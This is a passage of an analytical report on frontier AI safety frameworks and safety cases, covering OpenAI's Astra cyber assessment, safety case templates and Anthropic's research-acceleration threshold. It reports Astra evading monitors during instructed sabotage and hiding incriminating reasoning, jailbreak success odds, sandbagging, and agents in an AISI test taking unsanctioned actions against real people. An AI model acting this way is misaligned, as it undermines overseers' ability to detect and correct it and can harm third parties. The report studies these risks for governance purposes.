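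OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra also did well on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. These demonstrations closely matched OpenAI's description of a Critical model, while the 100% score could not show how far Astra's abilities exceeded the test.

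OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking features.

Readers cannot check that judgement against a target, because OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try independently had an 8.5% chance of success, a user would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once in eight tries. The user would still have to get past separate classifiers and monitoring, but OpenAI did not publish a rate for all the layers combined.

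Another safeguard had weakened. OpenAI monitors the reasoning its models write out while they work, and its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely to break safety rules in the first place. A control threshold set in advance would have made it clear whether the monitoring was still good enough for a model with these abilities.

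It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It stopped some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the large run on 28 August. If the new controls were the missing Critical standard, OpenAI could resume once it had specified them. But it wrote them under time pressure, while already developing a model that might need them. Campos and colleagues want companies to set targets before training to avoid that pressure.

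OpenAI has said it will revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release.

### Google DeepMind and the European code

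Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the version that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed, they cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI research. Most of these areas have a single level, without OpenAI's distinction between High and Critical. The company also has levels for instrumental reasoning, which concern whether a model could work around human control, but it calls them "exploratory" and sets no acceptable-risk criteria for them.

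Google DeepMind is strongest on security. It pairs its capability levels with RAND's security levels and gives a reason for each pairing. For example, it recommends substantially stronger security for some models because a thief could use them to build still more powerful ones. Of the twelve companies, it comes closest to the pairing that Campos and colleagues propose, and it scored highest for explaining why the thresholds belong together. It is vaguer about misuse, listing safeguards that it "may include" once a model reaches the relevant level. It also scored highest for watching risks outside the model, although one of the signs it watches is how fast its own AI research is accelerating.

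The European Union gives these documents some legal force. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show that it complies by signing the code of practice and supplying a framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, signatories define tiers for each systemic risk, which must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current level. Companies decide where to set the tiers. A tier can be measurable without an estimate of the probability of harm, so the code does not require the calculation that a key risk indicator depends on.

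### Compared with a driving indicator

Both methods require the developer to set a threshold before the results come in. Crossing a driving indicator's threshold shows that a named claim is false. When a model reaches a threshold such as 60% on a hacking test, the developer has to meet a higher standard, but no claim has failed and nothing has gone wrong.

The key control indicator is closer to a driving indicator. If a safety case claimed that safeguards stop 95% of criminal groups, but tests showed that they stop only 80%, the claim would be false. The developer would have to improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, much as a robotaxi company would have to restrict its fleet.

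Unlike a named claim, a risk model shows how good the safeguards need to be and how that changes as models improve. Denney and Pai's model of the taxiing aircraft does the same, and they can update every important input from tests and operations. An AI developer can update its estimate of how well the safeguards work, but it has little evidence about how much a model increases a criminal group's chance of success. If its estimate of that increase is ten times too low, every indicator can stay within its threshold while the true risk is far above the tolerance. Ratiu and colleagues' meta-indicator for unforeseen losses would reveal the error only after a disaster.

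### Numbers or descriptions?

The main argument for numerical thresholds is that outsiders can hold a company to them. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a violation is hard to prove if the framework only promises to prevent "meaningful uplift". Numbers also make it obvious when a company lowers its standards, though they did not stop xAI from doing so. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final policy, published the following month, omitted the thresholds.

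Numerical indicators can also make risk seem better understood than it is. Campos and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand in detail how AI would cause severe harm, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that meeting a given safeguard target keeps risk within a tolerance. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, was too small to show whether the model was above or below the numerical threshold. Tests also go out of date, as ExploitBench did when Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the model.

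A threshold that describes a dangerous act stays useful longer than one based on a test score. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold for cybersecurity well over a year before it tested Astra, and the wording still made sense for a model too capable for a standard test to measure. The drawback is that such wording requires a judgment about what counts as "many" systems and how "hardened" they must be, and the company that wants to release the model currently makes that judgment.

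The case for using numbers is strongest for safeguards. Testers can attack a filter thousands of times at little cost, and outside experts can repeat the test. This produces a failure rate that a company can compare with a limit. OpenAI already publishes refusal rates, so it could also publish the rate it requires before release. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe rest on expert judgement, so a company would be more honest to give a wide range, with its reasoning, than a single figure.

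## Safety cases for frontier AI and the claims an indicator could watch

Unlike Campos and colleagues' risk thresholds, a driving indicator is tied to a claim that would be refuted if the indicator were violated. Researchers have been trying to write such claims for frontier AI since 2024, but they have mostly produced templates and sketches, not finished safety cases for particular models.

### From a proposal to templates

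*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the main early proposal, came from GovAI and divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the model, who can use it and how long the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the model meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments.

A safety case covers a single model, unlike a policy such as Anthropic's, which covers all of a company's models. A safety case is also more demanding, because the developer must explain why models below the company's capability thresholds are safe enough to release, not just show that its model is below them.

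One sample objective in the paper is that the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the rule of three, confirming this from experience would take about 30 million years without such an event, so the developer would have to rely on argument. The sample safety case uses an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to make it do so. It includes a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, the software that people build around a model. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

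In August 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, announced that it would also sketch safety cases with AI companies and research groups. It thought that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, but that more capable models would need other arguments, which nobody could yet make in full. In February 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues repeated in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that they could not yet write full and correct safety cases. They did not know how to word the top claim or quantify confidence in an argument.

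Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes inability cases for models that lack dangerous abilities and safeguard-based cases for models that have them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists safety case sketches for several other problems, including models that secretly pursue their own goals. None of the work it lists had gone through formal peer review.

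### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the most detailed examples of a safety case. It shows how a developer could argue that a model, even without safeguards, lacks the ability to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

The argument starts with the easiest dangerous scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. In the main scenario, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. This person might be a data analyst who knows little about security and has a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The developer must show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of an apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

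Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the developer substitutes hacking exercises in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target system. These exercises are easy to grade, but substituting them for the real test adds further assumptions.

| Claim | Support | How it could fail after release |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack | Monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline | Harm spreads faster than the developer can respond |
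| The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level | Low scores on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws | The scores rise |
| The exercises and thresholds reflect real attacks | Trials with people of known skill, and expert opinion | Attackers succeed in ways that the exercises do not cover |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Test records, independent review, and extra training on similar tasks | Somebody finds better tools or prompts, or has better training data |

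The last claim covers two problems. Testers may not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately do badly (sandbagging). In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. They also assumed, without offering evidence, that there were no other important sources of error.

The template also treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign probabilities instead. If an argument needed ten independent claims and each was 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%.

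### An indicator for one claim

The template does not include a safety performance indicator, but a developer could add one to the claim about exercises in finding flaws. For example, if apprentices working without AI solve 30 of 100 exercises, the developer could set the threshold at 20 to leave a margin.

| Part of the indicator | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Claim | With publicly available tools and a budget of $1,000 per exercise, the model solves fewer than 20 of the 100 exercises |
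| Metric | The number it solves in a test that the developer repeats every month after release |
| Threshold | 20 |
| What a violation falsifies | The claim above, which removes the support for saying that the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level |
| Response | Block help with finding flaws immediately, then write a new safety case that relies on safeguards, or withdraw the model |

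The full test would cost up to $100,000 a month, which a frontier developer could afford. As in driving, a violation would refute the claim. It would not prove that a real attacker could use the model to break into a power station, because the exercises are only proxies for real attacks. The developer would still have to act, because its argument that the model was safe would no longer hold.

Goemans and colleagues point out that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, which is a reason to decide in advance how to respond to a warning. They also note that no developer can effectively recall a model once it has published the weights. A developer planning to publish the weights would need a much larger margin before release, because it could not act on any warning the indicator gave afterwards.

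### When ability rises and the model stays the same

The budget is part of the claim because a model's score depends heavily on how much computation the testers allow. They usually measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If the example model followed that pattern, it would reach the illustrative threshold of 20% at about 14 million tokens, but a developer that tested it with 2 million would report a score of only 5%.

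Attackers could easily afford the larger budget. AISI's attempts, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost an average of about $10 each, so the non-expert in the template, who has $1,000, could pay for about a hundred. That number will rise as prices fall.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, found the same effect in newer models. It measured the longest hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the hours of work a skilled human would need. For the most capable models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget misses more capability with each generation. However, extra tokens made no difference on a set of healthcare questions.

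A robotaxi's readings can also change when its software does not, such as when the company sends it to busier streets. But a count of buffer-zone entries records what the cars did on the road, whereas an ability test is meant to find the most that anyone could get the model to do. The test result depends on how hard the testers try, so a careless test produces a reassuringly low score. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and that attackers may keep their best methods secret.

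A partial remedy is to check whether the score is still rising when the test's budget runs out. AISI treats a score that is still rising as a lower limit. If the indicator followed this rule, a developer could not use a score of 15 to support its claim unless the score had levelled off or the test had used the attacker's full budget.

The most capable models have already progressed beyond the template's example. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models went from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. A developer could raise the threshold to expert level, but this would only help temporarily. Once OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, it could no longer make an inability argument even at its highest threshold. Such arguments may still work for weaker models and for other dangers.

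### Claims about safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that can already give dangerous help. Its top claim is that, with its safeguards, the model does not raise expected harm above a set threshold.

To support the claim that its safeguards keep risk below a threshold, the developer gives testers a set of harmful requests and records how many hours they need to get each one past the safeguards. Banning testers would interrupt the work, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time it would take to get a new account. To calculate the risk, it combines these results with estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. Testing continues after release, and the developer has to respond before the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

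The argument depends on the claim that the developer can correct a growing risk within a month. The developer therefore forecasts the risk a month ahead, including the worst case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month figure is arbitrary, and a real developer would choose a period it could reliably meet.

The claim that a developer fixes serious ways around its safeguards within 30 days of learning of them would suit an indicator well. The developer could record how many days each fix took. One late fix would refute the claim, even if nobody had used the gap to cause harm. Bounty programmes already give developers cases to time. The estimate of total risk is much harder to check, as it is in Campos and colleagues' method.

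### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have taken too little from established safety practice. Advocates recommend safety cases for AI partly because industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them, but Feakins and colleagues reason that this justification no longer applies if the AI versions leave out those industries' methods.

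Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly start too late. Engineers normally begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. In aviation, test flights are only part of the argument, and much of the rest concerns decisions that engineers made while designing the aircraft. An AI developer could similarly record what it did during training, such as removing material about weapons from the data.

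They also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument to connect the two. The missing argument matters because monitoring and an emergency plan are evidence that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond, not that the model cannot enable one. A better claim would be that the developer can detect and stop such attacks before they do unacceptable harm, which it could test with drills.

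The hazards are also poorly defined. Some AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause harm on that scale, and who makes that decision.

The complaint about timing is less convincing for the period after release. Goemans and colleagues require monitoring and revision, and Clymer and colleagues require continued testing. Ratiu and colleagues credit Habli, one of the York critics, with helping to introduce the "dynamic" safety case, which engineers keep up to date while a system is in use. The AI proposals have adopted at least part of that idea.

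Recent events support the critics on development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still building their models. AISI had such an incident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A safety case that covers only the decision to release a model does not address this kind of harm.

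Feakins and colleagues' own example covers development, release and the period after release for two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only appears to share its developer's goals. Its evidence comes from published research rather than a particular model, so it does not show that a developer could complete such an argument. The researchers acknowledge that AI lacks the established standards that other industries use to derive their safety requirements.

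### The case for new methods

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that borrowing more from older industries may not be enough, because traditional safety cases assume that engineers know the system's boundaries, how its parts work and how it can fail. But AI developers train a model first and discover many of its abilities afterwards.

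Developers often have no correct answer to test a model against, so they may have to argue that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces. When a company builds a product on another firm's model, the supplier may change the model without notice, and the company's safety case would then no longer describe the system in use.

Lee and colleagues want to keep safety cases but adapt them, and they propose new templates for problems such as frequent updates. The two positions are largely compatible. A developer can record its decisions from the start of training without knowing everything the model will be able to do, but it cannot list every hazard in advance, however carefully it keeps records.

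### A model without an operating area

Waymo's cars do one job in particular cities. Unexpected things still happen on the streets, as when an injured woman ended up in front of a Cruise car, but engineers know most of the ways a car can hurt someone. If an area proves too difficult, Waymo can stop driving there.

A general model has no comparable limits. Buhl, Sett and colleagues expect that the setting for a frontier safety case will often be a widespread release, in which many people use the model for whatever they like. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. Goemans and colleagues ask how a developer could know it had identified every important route to harm, and suggest this uncertainty may be the core challenge for frontier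 safety cases.

The open setting also makes rates hard to interpret. A developer could count dangerous answers per million conversations, but a surge in harmless requests, such as requests for recipes, would lower the rate without making anyone safer. Similarly, more motorway driving can lower an automated vehicle's overall crash rate and hide a problem with pedestrians.

Developers can still impose some limits through access. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features to a few testers, which is roughly equivalent to keeping a robotaxi off certain streets. Lee and colleagues' case study is a system that evaluates government tenders. A product with such a specific task is much easier to describe in a safety case than the general model it is built on.

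For the general model, the claims that an indicator could usefully watch are narrow ones that specify a task, an attacker or a deadline.

| Claim | What would refute it | Usable with an indicator? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified every important route to harm | An attack that nobody foresaw | No, because the warning would come with the harm |
| The model cannot do a particular task on a stated budget | A repeated test | Yes, until models become capable of the task |
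| Skilled testers need at least a stated number of hours to get past the safeguards | A faster success | Yes, if the testers are at least as good as the attackers |
| The developer fixes serious gaps in its safeguards within a month | A late fix | Yes, for the gaps that it knows about |

The claim about fixing gaps is the closest to a driving claim, because it concerns the product people are using and the developer can check it against dated records. It also has the same blind spot as the buffer-zone count, since a developer cannot time its response to a gap that only criminals have found.

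## Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

AI companies also have dated records of how quickly their own models improve. Anthropic has set a threshold for this speed, because a company whose AI does much of its research could develop dangerous models before safeguards are ready. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. The public record leading up to this is fuller than for any other frontier AI threshold. It includes measurements from several dates, a check by outsiders and a dispute about the result.

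### The rule

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sets a threshold for AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. It is concerned about fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now it measures only AI research, which suits current models and is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also bring on the other dangers very quickly.

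The company will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also treat the threshold as met if AI dramatically accelerates progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
2. It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from AI automating research or engineering, and not from more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
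3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a company that triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold yearly gain. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so the yearly gain becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the gain itself, to 18-fold, would multiply the rate of progress by only about 1.3 (ln 18 ÷ ln 9).

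### Why doubling researchers' output is not enough

Anthropic notes that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the results. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) attributes the large gap between the two to computing power. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it as well as on the algorithms researchers find. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, so thinking of ideas twice as fast does not let them find improvements twice as fast.

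Applying this reasoning to Anthropic's example gives a simple formula. Suppose that computing power grows as before and AI multiplies researchers' output by *u*. Suppose also that researchers' work and experimental computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, as in the simple economic model that Cotra uses. Algorithms then improve √*u* times as fast. They account for half the progress in the example, so the overall rate, as a multiple of the baseline, is

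*r* = (1 + √*u*) / 2.

| Researchers' output | Rate of progress | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 9-fold |
| 2 times | 1.21 | 14-fold |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| 9 times | 2 | 81-fold |
| 12 times | 2.23 | 135-fold |

Doubling researchers' output speeds up progress by only about 21%, and reaching the threshold takes a ninefold increase in output. Cotra roughly estimates that output had to rise four- to ninefold for progress to double at first, and perhaps tenfold by November 2026. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each new one takes more work.

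Several popular measures of AI's usefulness are poor guides to the threshold. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagree. If output had only just doubled, this increase in code would mean about 1.2 times as much progress.

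Staff estimates are at the other extreme. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Using that figure in the formula would put the company above the threshold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It had already warned, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that people struggle to answer such questions accurately (METR, 2026).

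### The August reading

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic had changed the research threshold since its previous risk report, so the August result is not directly comparable with earlier ones. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and internal systems. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

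*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the report's estimate that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that its models had started improving faster in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but it thought AI had become a key factor in keeping up the faster pace.

The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2.

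In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR called the "early warning threshold". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

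METR also thought that the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The criticism is fair, because "less than a factor of 2" was accurate for the actual figure of 1.97 but would have been equally accurate for 1.2. Only 1.97 is a sign that the company should prepare to cross the threshold.

Anthropic was no more specific on 1 September, when it released its next leading model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) judged the model's ability to accelerate research to be "in line with current trends". This is not reassuring, because the trend was already close to the threshold.

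### METR's October assessment

The August review was part of a larger investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to study AI's effect on Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

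The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025. METR included unreleased models, dating each from when most employees could use it.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 |
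| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

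Even the narrower interval is too wide to establish whether the ratio was above 2. Treated as a rough probability distribution, it implies a chance of between 40% and 55% that it was. In Anthropic's example, the interval runs from a 27-fold to a 470-fold yearly gain.

METR's baseline also differs from the one in the policy. Anthropic has to compare its current pace with the fastest it sustained without much help from AI, whereas METR used the average for one period. METR acknowledges that this period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. But if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, the baseline was too high and the true acceleration was greater than METR estimated.

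The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. But the rule requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's estimate easily meets that requirement.

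Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

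The explanation is reasonable, since describing how Anthropic sped up its research could help competitors do the same. But the missing evidence on bottlenecks bears on whether the acceleration will reinforce itself, which is one of the rule's conditions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check that finding without the analysis.

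### The November filings

At the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and then amended it. Zinner compared the versions and found that Anthropic had rewritten the passage on research acceleration twice in about two weeks.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
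|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had already failed to notice one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

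The apparent contradiction between the documents of 9 and 10 November comes from their difference in scope. The system card concerned one model, while the prospectus focused on the company's overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

According to the system card, Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's researchers. METR (2026) tested an early version in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though it was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. In a later assessment, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers did report "signs of life".

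Anthropic first announced the safety finding in its share prospectus, which is an unusual place for one. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. The reason may be legal, since a company can be liable to investors for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, whereas nobody can enforce its voluntary policy. Investors also had a strong interest in knowing how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which would raise about $56 billion to $63 billion for the company before fees.

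### What Anthropic did next

Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans five measures for this threshold:

- It will carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models.
- It will assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings and partly by testing whether its own audits can miss problems.
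- It will get better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined.
- It will publish risk reports on the progress of this work, with review by at least one outside expert body.

Anthropic says that in October, before it declared the threshold met, it achieved the goal on finding ways around its safeguards. The policy sets no deadline for the other measures, and none of the five requires the company to slow its research. Anthropic's non-binding recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, and include protection against attackers backed by leading states and controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models.

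In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data, was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. It does not appear to have announced any new safeguard or restriction as a result by early December. The closest response was the delay in training its next model, but Amodei did not attribute that delay to the threshold.

Basing the decision on future models also makes it harder to tell which duties apply. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater research-related risks than any it has analysed publicly. Its two conditional promises to delay depend on a model passing the threshold. Anthropic had not publicly identified a model that met either condition, so it could declare the threshold met without clearly triggering either duty. The next regular risk report is due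 by about mid-February 2027, six months after the last one.

### Was the decision late?

Critics mostly argue that Anthropic should have declared the threshold met sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. Cotra relied on the public version of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, without access to the redacted evidence, and gave more weight to METR's central estimate of about 2 than to the difference between METR's baseline and Anthropic's.

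Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the finding that the new model had not met the threshold, given what METR had published days earlier. The objection is partly right. The rule on acceleration concerns how fast a company's models improve from one to the next, so testing a single model against it makes little sense. A model could be an ordinary step along a trend that is twice as steep as before. But Anthropic had already declared the threshold met for the company as a whole by the time the criticism appeared on 11 November.

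Mowshowitz also calls Anthropic's assessments "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement call, though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. The August report fits this description. Its estimate of 1.97 had too wide a margin of error to show whether the threshold had been crossed, so Anthropic had to make a judgement. In May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, it activated the stronger safeguards. In August 2026, it could not rule out that the research threshold had been crossed either, but it treated that threshold as unmet, so uncertainty no longer counts in favour of acting under the research rule.

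### Compared with a violated driving indicator

The illustrative robotaxi fleet's monthly rate of buffer-zone entries was also too close to its threshold to be conclusive, but the fleet could drive another 200,000 miles the next month to collect more data. Anthropic gets new data points only when it builds new models, so measuring the acceleration more precisely requires continuing the research it is worried about.

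A lower threshold of 1.5 would have helped, because METR's main interval begins there. The same data would have been fairly strong evidence that Anthropic had passed it, although some of METR's alternative analyses would still not have supported that conclusion. In version 3.4, Anthropic accepts that earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but it has not added any for research.

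Crossing the threshold also refutes less than a driving violation does, because doubled progress does not show that any safeguard has failed. METR thought the risk from the July models was low whether or not Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A factor of 2 is a reasonable place for a warning, but Anthropic had nothing to calibrate it against, since no record of past accidents shows that danger begins there rather than at 1.5 or 4.

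The incentives also differ. No robotaxi company wants its cars to enter more buffer zones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If so, the indicator measures something that Anthropic is working hard to increase. This makes it especially important to decide in advance how to respond to a high reading, which much of the company will see as success.

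A ladder of restrictions like Ratiu and colleagues', applied to AI research, might start with extra monitoring of AI agents, then limit the experiments they can run without approval, and finally pause the most autonomous work. Anthropic's planned measures include the monitoring but no later steps, so the policy requires nothing more if the acceleration rises from 2 to 3.

### A forecast as the trigger

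The word "expect" in the rule allowed Anthropic to act before its measurements were conclusive. The company's reason is that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Benchmark scores reveal faster research only after it has produced better models.

The delay can leave a company's safety plans out of date. Suppose a company has the ninefold annual baseline from Anthropic's example, and its rate of progress doubles in January, but the new trend becomes clear only in July. By then its models have made a ninefold gain instead of the threefold gain expected at the old rate, so they are three times further ahead than its safety plans assumed. Anthropic's admission that it recognized one earlier acceleration only afterwards suggests that this is a real problem.

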